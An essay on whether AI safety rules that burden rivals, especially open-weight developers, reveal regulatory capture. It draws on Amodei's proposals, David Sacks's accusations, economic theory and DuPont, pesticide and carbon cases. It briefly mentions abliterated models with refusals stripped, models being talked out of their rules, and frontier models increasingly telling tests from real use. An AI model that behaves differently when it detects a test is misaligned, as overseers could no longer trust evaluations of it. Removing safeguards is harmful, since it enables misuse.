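# When an AI safety rule falls on the proposer's rivals because they carry the risk

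## Who pays for an AI rule, and why critics ask

AI companies sometimes ask governments to regulate them. When the proposed rule would mostly burden the proposer's competitors, critics tend to conclude that its real purpose is commercial and that safety is a pretext. That is often a fair guess, but it fails when the competitors pose a danger that the proposer doesn't, for example because they publish their models for anyone to modify, guard them poorly or skip safety tests. Someone who cared only about the danger would also write a rule that burdens those competitors.

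One current proposal shows how unevenly the burden of an AI rule can fall. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out principles for American AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to a Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the principles would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, meaning among the most capable of their time. Government bodies or approved outside testers would examine the models, and a regulator could block the release of any model whose risks it found unacceptable. A simplified, imaginary law along these lines would forbid anyone to release a frontier model until an approved tester has checked that it gives no serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

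Suppose first that the developer sells a *closed model*, which users reach only through a service the developer controls. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around it and ban abusive accounts, and the tester examines the model and these safeguards together. If they fail, engineers tighten a filter and resubmit. If somebody finds a flaw after release, the developer fixes it on its own servers. To comply with the rule, this company pays the tester's fee and spends some staff time and perhaps a few weeks.

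The same sentence of law would also apply to the developer of an *open-weight model*. This company publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Filters on the company's servers don't protect copies that users run on their own machines. Third parties can also remove the refusals trained into the model. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes these "abliterated" copies, many of which are available on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. A competent tester therefore has to examine the model with its refusals removed. If it fails, the developer can either retrain it until it lacks the dangerous ability or keep the weights private, which would mean giving up the product for a company whose business is publishing weights.

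If a tester examined both models exactly as they ship, the open-weight developer would pay about as much as the closed one, but the test would miss what people do with the open-weight model after downloading it. A test that covers those uses costs the open-weight developer more, but those uses are also the reason the test is worth running.

The *incidence* of an AI rule is how its costs are divided among the firms it affects. Economists use the term mostly for taxes. Openness affects a rule's incidence, but so does size. A test that costs a million dollars is negligible for a large laboratory and may be a year's budget for a startup, regardless of what either publishes.

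### Why a firm might want a costly rule

The suspicion has a basis in economics. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) analysed how a dominant firm can gain by raising its competitors' production costs. Unlike selling below cost to drive a rival out of business, this strategy requires no period of losses. It can be profitable even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs produces less, which lets the price rise. Salop and Scheffman include regulation among the methods, noting that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge at its existing output by more than it raises that firm's average cost.

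Under that condition, a company can profit from a rule that it also has to follow, which weakens the defense "but we would have to comply as well". Suppose a testing mandate adds $1 per unit to the incumbent's costs and $4 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2 as the rivals cut back. The incumbent pays for compliance and still makes $1 more per unit. This strategy works best where customers can't easily do without the product. In a later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1987) found that such strategies don't necessarily require market power in the classical sense.

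*Regulatory capture* is the broader idea that an industry can shape regulation to serve its own interests. In its classic form, described by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms back strict rules such as licensing to keep newcomers out. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies a variant called "Bootlegger and Baptist" to AI. The name comes from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because the bans brought them customers. In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and big developers are the bootleggers. The institute grants that many of the advocates are sincere and that the developers may share their worries, but it objects that the compliance costs still fall on smaller firms.

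### The cost-incidence test

Critics of AI companies mostly use this economics to judge a proposer's sincerity. In the *cost-incidence test*, they look at whether the proposed rule costs the proposer or mainly its rivals. The test appeals to them because nobody can inspect a chief executive's motives, and every company says it cares about safety. But an outsider who has read the rule and knows something about how the firms make money can work out roughly who loses what.

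*Against AI Regulatory Capture*, a Townhall opinion column from September 2026, judges Amodei's proposals by who would pay for them. Amodei had just published the first part of his essay, which asked for transparency and third-party audits but, the column complains, left out product liability. The column argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a startup can't, whereas liability grows with what a product does, "and that would cost Anthropic." It names Meta, with its open models, as the competitor most exposed.

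Ten weeks later, the second essay did address liability. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants to keep existing civil liability and hold companies responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed the AI rules. By the column's standard this should count in his favour, though perhaps only a little, since keeping the existing law costs companies less than adding to it.

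Proposers also appeal to this test when it favors them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi quotes this line in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and only partly accepts it, saying that the company sometimes takes a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Both sides treat sacrifice as evidence of sincerity, but critics also treat its absence as evidence of insincerity.

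### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known use of the charge dates from October 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, argued in a short essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), that people should stop pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

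A quarrel about state law was behind this. Axios' *New AI battle* reports that the White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt", and that Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 after the moratorium failed. The bill requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. No other major AI company publicly supported it.

Clark found the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on most things and would have preferred a single federal standard, but Congress was slow. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. His most direct answer to Sacks's accusation, which named startups as the victims, was that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole ecosystem. If the thresholds work as Clark described, the costs fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors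 instead. On this point the two men disagreed about who would pay, which can be checked by reading a statute, without judging Anthropic's motives.

By late 2026 Sacks had left the czar's post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, but he had not changed his mind. In July, during a fight over Chinese open-weight models, he said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). After Amodei's first essay, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In the same post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to stop pretending that evaluators must "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". He wrote that holding out for their preferred regulatory framework would show "another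 bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks's complaint became more specific in October, when he objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (floating-point operations, a measure of total computation). Sacks conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but said the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he put it at about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is a much better argument than "fear-mongering" because it identifies a specific flaw and implies a fix, which is to raise the threshold.

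Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reprints an Axios article of 2 December in which Sacks still alleges "regulatory capture". He says audits and similar measures are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't suit the many small custom models that businesses use. Congress had passed nothing by then.

Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who favours obligations like those in the EU's AI Act, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies "form a safety cartel".

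### What policy experts feared

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers some systematic evidence on how people who work on AI policy think about capture, and it differs from what the Sacks exchange would suggest. In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American with a few from Britain and the EU. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The experts described what AI companies wanted from policy and how the companies tried to get it.

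Most of the experts interviewed worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation, or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect market competition, and two of those experts played the idea down. One said that developers weren't seeking regulation to protect them from competitors because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. Another thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer came closer to Sacks's view, suggesting that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. The experts most often named agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews) and advocacy (13) as the ways industry influences policy. Most did not think that American AI policy was already captured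 by industry.

The study is small, its sample wasn't random, and the industry has changed a lot since early 2024. The remark about commercialisation is especially out of date, because Anthropic was preparing a public share offering by the autumn of 2026. I would expect the same interviews today to produce more than three mentions of competition.

The same interviews today would probably yield more than three mentions of competition.

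Two of the study's observations hold up better. The first is that capture can make rules more lenient. One interviewee described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act through a broad definition of its open-source exemption, so lobbying may explain an open-weight developer's exemption from a rule as much as it explains a closed developer's support for one. Second, Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of capture accusations from companies that stand to gain by them. Their examples include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the head of Hugging Face. If profiting from a position on a rule proved bad faith, many of the accusers would be acting in bad faith too.

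### Where the inference breaks

Suppose a dairy that already pasteurises its milk campaigns for a law requiring every dairy to do so. The law would cost it nothing, but competitors that sell raw milk would have to buy equipment, and some might close. A public-health officer with no stake in any dairy would ask for the same law, because raw milk carries the infection risk, even though the campaign looks terrible on the cost-incidence test. The dairy's owner may be greedy, or worried about sick children, or both. We can't infer the motive from who pays, because the same dairies would pay in every case.

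Critics of AI proposals make this mistake when they infer a bad motive from a burden on rivals who pose a distinct danger. Avoiding it requires asking why the burden falls on a particular firm. A *risk-targeted burden* falls on a firm because of a danger it poses, and would fall on any firm posing the same danger. A *rival-targeted burden* falls on a firm because it competes with the proposer, regardless of the danger it poses. The imaginary testing law is risk-targeted with respect to openness, because if Anthropic published Claude's weights, its model would be tested with refusals removed too. A law that excused the proposer's models from testing, or barred a competitor's model after it had passed, would be rival-targeted. Real bills can mix the two, and a flat audit fee may burden a small firm out of proportion to any danger it poses.

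When Sacks refers to competitors who "aren't even at the frontier", he assumes, without arguing for it, that a model behind the frontier isn't dangerous enough to need an evaluator. The Axios article includes safety advocates' longstanding reply that smaller models have their own risks, especially models that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Anthropic's motives don't settle this disagreement, which is about how dangerous the models are.

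Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: who pays, why the proposer wants the rule, and whether the rule is any good. The first can mostly be answered from the rule's text and the firms' accounts, but motive needs other evidence. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without a stake share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10% or more. This counts against the idea that the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't show that a particular clause in a bill is there for safety's sake. Motives can also be mixed. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies calling for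 a slowdown have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety".

Whether the rule is good depends on how much danger it removes and how much harm it does, including by weakening competition. A greedy proposer can still get this right, and the R Street Institute's point about the Baptists is that a sincere one can get it wrong. Calling a rule "capture" tends to obscure this question. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a rule that benefits the public doesn't count, however much the rule costs the company's rivals. Anyone who alleges capture in that sense is already claiming that the rule is bad, and needs more than a list of who pays to show it.

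## What an uneven burden shows about motive

When a proposed rule would fall mainly on the proposer's rivals, critics are right to become more suspicious. How much more depends on how often a sincere company would have proposed the same rule. Under Bayes' rule, evidence supports a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, 100 companies each propose a safety rule. Half seek an advantage over competitors and half are sincere, so before reading any of the rules, a critic should put the chance that a given company seeks advantage at 50%. Of the 50 advantage-seekers, 45 propose a rule that mainly burdens rivals. In the first case, the rivals are no more dangerous than the proposers. Sincere companies then have no particular reason to burden them, but 15 of the 50 propose rules that do so anyway, for instance because the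 rivals are smaller. Advantage-seekers therefore proposed 45 of the 60 rules that mainly burden rivals, so a critic who sees such a rule should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose that the rivals do carry the risk. Most sincere companies would also propose a rule that burdens them, because a rule that missed them would miss the danger. Say 40 of the 50 do, a probability of 0.8. There are now 85 rival-burdening rules, and 45 of them still come from advantage-seekers. The suspicion comes to about 53%, hardly more than before the critic read the rule. In symbols, with *A* for a proposer that seeks advantage, *S* for a sincere one and *B* for a rule that burdens rivals:

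$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B \mid A)\,P(A) + P(B \mid S)\,P(S)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

Advantage-seekers would probably also propose such rules more often when their rivals are dangerous, since they'd have a respectable argument for them. But this can make little difference, as raising the 0.9 to 0.95 only increases the suspicion from 53% to 54%.

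A critic who thinks the rivals are equally likely to be riskier or not should use 0.55, midway between 0.3 and 0.8, for the sincere company. The suspicion is then 62%. The critic can change that much only by finding out how dangerous the rivals are, not by learning more about who bears the burden.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who already puts the chance of a commercial motive at 80%, perhaps because of the company's record, ends at 82% if the rivals carry the risk. They may be right about the company, but nearly all of their suspicion comes from what they believed before they looked at the rule.

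By the same arithmetic, sparing the rivals is weaker evidence of sincerity when they carry the risk. If the rivals are no riskier, a proposal that spares them cuts the suspicion of advantage-seeking from 50% to 12.5%, because sincere companies make such proposals far more often than advantage-seekers do. If the rivals carry the risk, the suspicion falls only to 33%, because a sincere company would then usually have proposed a rule that targeted that risk.

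### Two selection effects

A sincere company has often already dealt with the dangers it worries about. Suppose an AI developer fears that thieves will steal its model weights, spends $50 million on security, and a year later asks Congress to require the same of everyone. The mandate would cost it almost nothing and might cost each unprepared competitor $50 million. This difference would count against the developer under the cost-incidence test, as it did against the dairy that already pasteurised its milk, because the test covers only future costs. Critics can partly correct for this by including what the proposer has already spent. They should give most weight to money it spent before any law was in prospect, since an insincere company might also prepare early for a rule it planned to lobby for.

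The other effect works against the proposer. A company that wants an advantage can campaign only about the real dangers that its competitors pose. Each of its claims may be true, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the bias, which lies in what the company leaves out.

Another invented example shows how the two effects work in opposite directions. Suppose there are six equally serious dangers, three posed by the proposer and three by its rivals, and the proposer campaigns for three rules that each address a different one of its rivals' dangers. A company seeking an advantage would always choose those three. A sincere company that ignored who poses each danger would choose them one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three dangers from six. If we start from even odds that the proposer is seeking an advantage, its choice raises that probability to 95%.

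But suppose a sincere company in this position would already have fixed two of its own three dangers. Four would be left, and it would choose the rivals' three one time in four, which brings the suspicion down to 80%. If it had fixed all three, only the rivals' dangers would remain. Sincere and scheming companies would then make the same proposals, and the suspicion would stay at 50%. (This ignores whatever the fixing itself reveals about the company.)

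A single safety proposal that burdens rivals is weak evidence that the proposer is seeking an advantage. A long run of them is stronger evidence, but only if the proposer still poses serious dangers of its own, because how it treats those dangers is more informative. A company seeking an advantage would rarely back strict rules on its own dangers, so a company that campaigns about every danger except its own deserves the suspicion it gets.

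### Why motives mix

The companies discussed so far have been either sincere or scheming, but few real companies are so simple. Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the source of the theory that the R Street Institute applies to AI, that people often want protection through regulation rather than relief from it. His examples include airline executives who missed regulated prices and thirteenth-century London weavers who obtained a provision about cloth in the Magna Carta. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he wrote that industry and labour want regulators to provide "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits and jobs." He added that a carefully constructed regulation can do this while citizens believe that it serves only the public.

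In Bruce Yandle's story, the bootleggers and the Baptists are different people, so it's easy to say who wants what. In an AI company, they may work in the same building or be the same person. Some employees may have joined because they fear what AI could do, while others have sales targets, and both groups can welcome a rule that burdens a careless competitor. Whether such a company is sincere therefore has no single answer, and it's more useful to ask which parts of its proposal it would still support if they stopped hurting its competitors. Courts face the same mix of motives when they look for a protectionist purpose behind a law.

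In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the idea "perhaps novel but crude". It explains why some regulations find broad support, but not whether they deserve it. A later working paper, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), applies the theory to its author's own years in government and finds the pattern throughout, although the type of moral argument that wins varies greatly between administrations. A bootlegger therefore has a reason to pick whichever argument current officials like, which is another way that true claims can come from a selective speaker.

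A greedy proposer can still ask for a good rule, but officials have two reasons to care about the motive. A company that wants an advantage may distort the facts, so officials should discount any evidence that it alone controls. It will also keep lobbying about deadlines and exemptions after the rule has passed, and its motive helps predict which changes it will ask for. The first worry mostly disappears when outsiders can measure the danger themselves, which accounts for much of the difference between the chemical industry's most famous case and its pesticide cases.

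### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once widely used as refrigerants and as propellants in hairspray. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, was the largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, where it shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont resisted restrictions for over a decade, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, traced this reversal through congressional testimony, trade reports, price and production figures, and the recollections of DuPont officials.

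The danger was real, but the evidence for it grew unevenly. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2 to 4%. British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which no model had predicted. In 1987 research aircraft found chlorine monoxide in the hole, which tied the loss to chlorinated chemicals. A scientific panel reported in March 1988 that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by as much as 6% in winter.

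CFCs had meanwhile become a poor business. When American consumers and regulators turned against CFC aerosols in the 1970s, producers were left with too many factories, and prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes looked much more profitable. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and few companies had the engineering or the capital to make them. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of what a refrigerator cost. But customers wouldn't switch while cheap CFCs were available, so only regulation could create a market for the substitutes. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, later acknowledged that the substitutes had no chance against CFCs because of their higher price.

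Maxwell and Briscoe show that the gains went mainly to the large producers in industrial countries. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, which couldn't compete in the new chemicals. Those countries wanted access to the technology, and the negotiators promised to help but rejected mandatory licensing.

DuPont said it had followed the science. In the 1970s it had promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and in 1988, within a week of the panel's report, its senior managers decided to leave the business. One official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe find this unconvincing. They argue that the managers didn't need to discuss it because the company had understood since 1986 that its future lay in the substitutes, and the 1988 decision only sped up the move to them.

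People still disagree about how far the substitutes explain the reversal. European producers suspected at the time that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough. Maxwell and Briscoe describe its progress as limited. They say DuPont's scientists had identified replacements by the late 1970s, but found them too toxic or too costly and lost their funding when the political pressure eased. Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*, treats the end of that research as a deliberate delay after Ronald Reagan took office, and quotes the company's chairman in 1975 calling ozone depletion "a science fiction tale". By contrast, a speaker quoted in teaching material from Duke University credits DuPont with spending millions on alternatives while the science was still uncertain. The suggestion that expiring patents prompted the change seems unlikely, because the chronology in Smith (1998), in *Ethics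 of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, puts the expiry of the CFC patents in the 1940s. Smith also rules out a change of management.

The substitutes can't explain the timing by themselves. DuPont knew about them, and was earning little from CFCs, for years before it changed its position. The new factor in 1986 was the ozone hole, which raised the prospect of strict American regulation that would leave European competitors free. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the US aerosol ban, while European governments let their own companies carry on. An international treaty would bind everyone, and DuPont supported one only with assurances that the Europeans would gain no advantage. Most plausibly, the substitutes made regulation affordable for DuPont, and the threat of domestic rules made a treaty urgent.

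None of this shows clearly whether DuPont was acting on the science or seeking profit, because either motive would have led it to change course in 1986 and again in 1988. Better evidence comes from cases where safety and profit diverged. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. Some of DuPont's substitutes, the HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though much less. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with them, and it resisted when environmental groups proposed banning many of them around 1990.

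A company that chose which dangers to oppose based on who posed them would behave like this. But DuPont also had a fair argument that without HCFCs, users would keep their CFCs for longer and release more chlorine. One of the HCFCs it defended had less than 2% of the ozone-depleting potential of a common CFC. By 1991 it had accepted limits on the worst HCFCs, and its executives were urging the EPA to phase out CFCs faster, though by then a faster phase-out also helped DuPont sell substitutes.

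I think the commercial motive is likely but not proven. The motive made little difference to the ozone layer, because government scientists and academics had measured the damage themselves and the treaty restricted the chemicals no matter who made them. Maxwell and Briscoe even advise regulators to look for "coalitions of the green and the greedy". Congress accepted DuPont's help, but in 1990 it passed a windfall profits tax that took back some of what producers would otherwise have earned from the restricted supply of CFCs.

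### Pesticide makers against their own products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had invented and had once been the only company to sell. A critic who applied the cost-incidence test would take the suit as strong evidence of sincerity, because Syngenta was asking the government to ban its own product. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, gives a self-interested explanation. Once a patent expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap generic versions. If the original maker has a newer, patented alternative, a ban on the old product removes the generic competition and sends farmers to the expensive replacement. The company gives up a product that no longer earns it much, and the burden falls on its rivals.

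Perlman tested this idea on American limits for pesticide residues in food, known as tolerances, which suited the purpose because there are thousands of them and companies' requests to change them are public. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), her data covered changes between 1996 and 2015, and she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies' financial interests still explained a significant part of the changes. She also found that companies petitioned for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. In old congressional testimony, she found them lobbying for regulatory institutions that made it easier to get rid of such products systematically.

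Companies can do this because they know more about their products than the regulator does. When it suits them, they can hand over damaging evidence about an old pesticide or withhold evidence in its favour. Withholding works under *precautionary* rules, which keep a product off the market until somebody shows it is safe. Nobody has to prove the old pesticide is dangerous if its maker stops supplying data in its defence. Generic manufacturers may be unable or unwilling to pay for the studies themselves.

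The dispute over Syngenta's weedkiller metolachlor, first registered in 1976, illustrates the difficulty. According to the court's opinion in *Syngenta Crop v. US Enviro. Protect., et al*, the EPA had demanded more data from the registration holders, including Syngenta, and they did not submit it. The EPA left the registrations in place anyway. The opinion also records, in the company's favour, that the agency set up a programme in the early 1990s to encourage the replacement of riskier pesticides with safer ones. Syngenta's newer version, s-metolachlor, qualified as a reduced-risk product because it promised to lower exposure. Replacing the old weedkiller may well have been good for both the environment and Syngenta.

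Perlman extended the argument in a book that looks at drugs as well as pesticides. Winslett (2024) summarises it in his review, *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk*. When a company stops selling a drug, the American drug regulator may have to decide whether safety or efficacy was the reason, and a finding that it was can keep generic copies off the market. Of about 200 requests for such a decision since 2000, only nine involved a company behaving as her theory predicts, and the company got the decision it wanted in three of those. Perlman attributes the small number to deterrents such as reputational damage. The tactic was more common with pesticides, where harm is harder to trace to its cause and regulators rely more on the producer.

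Some of the older pesticides were surely dangerous, but danger doesn't explain the pattern of limits. If two pesticides have similar safety characteristics and the older, less profitable one tends to get the stricter limit, something besides safety is influencing the limits. This comparison separates the motives in Perlman's study, and it is much stronger evidence than the fact that generic makers bore the burden. However, the safety data largely come from the companies whose honesty is in question, and an old pesticide could be worse than its file suggests. Winslett's main criticism is that the book doesn't engage directly enough with rival explanations, so a reader can't tell how much of any trade barrier the theory explains.

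The costs reached well beyond the generic manufacturers. In 2007 Argentina complained at the World Trade Organization that wealthy countries' residue limits discriminated against farmers in developing countries, who used older and cheaper pesticides. In *Regulating Risk*, Perlman proposes a third possibility besides protectionism and honest regulation: regulators, without necessarily being corrupt or even careless, acted on what producers had chosen to tell them.

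The metolachlor case is a more worrying precedent for AI than DuPont's. Scientists with no stake in CFCs could fly an aircraft into the ozone hole to take their own measurements, but a regulator who relies on a developer's own tests to decide which models are dangerous is in a position much like the EPA's with metolachlor. When such a developer says that its competitors' models, or its own outdated ones, are too risky to sell, the claim needs outside testing, even if the developer appears to be making a sacrifice.

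### Companies that backed a price on carbon

The aluminium producer Alcoa uses a great deal of electricity, yet in 2009 it campaigned for a bill that would have made electricity from fossil fuels more expensive. The American Clean Energy and Security Act would have set up a national cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Alcoa's competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), links the disagreement to the companies' power sources. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectricity that supplied nearly 70% of its smelting. Noranda had one smelter, in Missouri, and bought its electricity from a utility that burned almost only coal.

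Kennard's model shows when a company profits from a rule that also raises its own costs. Two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. Regulation adds *c*₁ to the first firm's cost per unit and *c*₂ to the second firm's, and α measures the strength of demand. The first firm's profit is then

$$\pi_1 = \frac{(\alpha + c_2 - 2c_1)^2}{9}$$

The firm's own cost has twice the weight of its rival's in this formula, so a rule raises the firm's profit only if it costs the rival more than twice as much as it costs the firm. When α = 12, each firm earns 16 without regulation. A rule that costs the first firm 1 per unit and its rival 4 raises the first firm's profit to about 21.8 and cuts the rival's to 2.8. But if the rule costs the rival only 1.5, the first firm earns about 14.7, which is less than it earned without the rule. It then has no commercial reason to want the rule,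 even though the rule costs its rival more.

People who apply the cost-incidence test usually show that rivals would pay more and assume without checking that the proposer would gain. In Kennard's model, a moderately uneven burden leaves everyone worse off, so a company that supports such a rule must have some other reason.

The necessary gap depends on how many competitors there are and how many of them the rule covers. With five firms, all covered, a firm gains if the rule costs its rivals on average more than 1.25 times what it costs the firm itself. If two of the five are foreign and exempt, the average for the covered rivals must exceed 2.5 times the firm's own cost, because the foreign firms take some of the sales those rivals lose. A company that lobbies for a rule its foreign competitors can ignore therefore profits only if the rule costs its domestic competitors much more than it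 costs the company.

To test the idea, Kennard collected data on 8,216 publicly traded American companies in 276 industries. She counted a company as supporting the bill if it both disclosed lobbying on it and publicly endorsed it. She measured the bill's cost to a company's competitors by the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal power or, alternatively, in areas with coal reserves. Missing data reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. In both, companies were more likely to support the bill if their competitors faced high costs. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure raised the probability of support by around 70% relative to its low baseline. A company's own location in a high-cost area made no statistically significant difference.

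That last result is the most informative about motive. Having competitors near coal could raise a company's hopes of taking their customers, but there is no obvious reason it would affect the company's concern for the climate. Kennard warns that the estimates are only correlations, and industries whose members cluster around coal may differ from others in ways she didn't measure. The study also describes averages, so it can't establish whether Alcoa's executives cared about the climate. A company that bought hydropower out of conviction would have had the same dirty competitors and the same commercial interest.

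The evidence of motive is clearer for the electricity company Xcel, which opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado's voters approved in 2004. Once the standard was in force, Xcel found that it could comply easily, while its biggest competitors, which ran older and less efficient gas plants, could not. It gained market share and, having learned how the standard affected its competitors, joined the campaign for a stricter one in 2007.

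The danger in these cases was real, and the burden depended on it. Noranda would have paid more than Alcoa because its electricity produced more carbon dioxide, and Alcoa would have paid just as much if it had used the same coal as Noranda. This is a risk-targeted burden, as defined earlier, even if every company behind the bill wanted market share. The bill stalled in the Senate in 2010, so no company collected the gains, but investors had expected some to profit. After the House passed the bill, manufacturers' shares did worse on average than overall market movements would have predicted, but in many industries a minority did better.

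Kennard's model also implies that making a rule fairer, through subsidies or free permits for the dirtiest firms, can result in weaker regulation. This help lowers the average cost of compliance, which ought to make regulation easier to pass. But it also narrows the gap between competitors, so the cleaner firm gains less from the rule and lobbies less for it. The same effect gives outsiders a way to probe a proposer's motives, because a company that mainly wants the danger reduced should welcome help for the competitors who pose it. Outsiders could ask an AI developer that calls for mandatory safety tests whether it would also support public money to pay for its rivals' tests.

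## Risks that come from releasing model weights

A critic needs to know how dangerous the rivals are before inferring anything from the burden a rule puts on them. The hypothetical testing law falls most heavily on developers that publish their models' weights, so its fairness depends on whether publishing weights creates a danger that a closed service doesn't.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the protection of its filters and refusals, and it can't take the weights back. Even if it deletes its own file, people who have copies can keep them and pass them on. The developer can't see what people ask the model on private computers or what it answers, and it can't ban a user who is planning a crime. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing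 the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The permanence of a weight release matters most when the tests before release missed something. Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer each release a carefully tested model, and three months later a researcher finds a series of questions that gets real help with a biological weapon. The closed developer can add a filter for every user that afternoon and search its records for people who found the trick earlier. The open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, which a hospital or a bank would probably install, but somebody who wants the weapon will keep the old version.

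Testers also can't know how people will use or change a model after its release. Users connect it to new tools and train it further, so its abilities can grow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives further training as one reason a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm a model could do. It adds that testing before release has become harder because the newest models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

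Closed models also carry risks. People talk them into breaking their rules, and a thief who steals the weights can run the model without any of the filters on the developer's servers. Publishing weights is permanent, but it is harmless if the model can't help anyone do serious harm. The danger of a particular release depends on what the model can do and on what people could already do without it.

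### Marginal risk

Much of what a model can explain is also in textbooks, on the internet and in other models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open releases by their *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Their framework has six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and assesses the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

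Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk. They also found that researchers who seemed to disagree had often studied different steps of the framework. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

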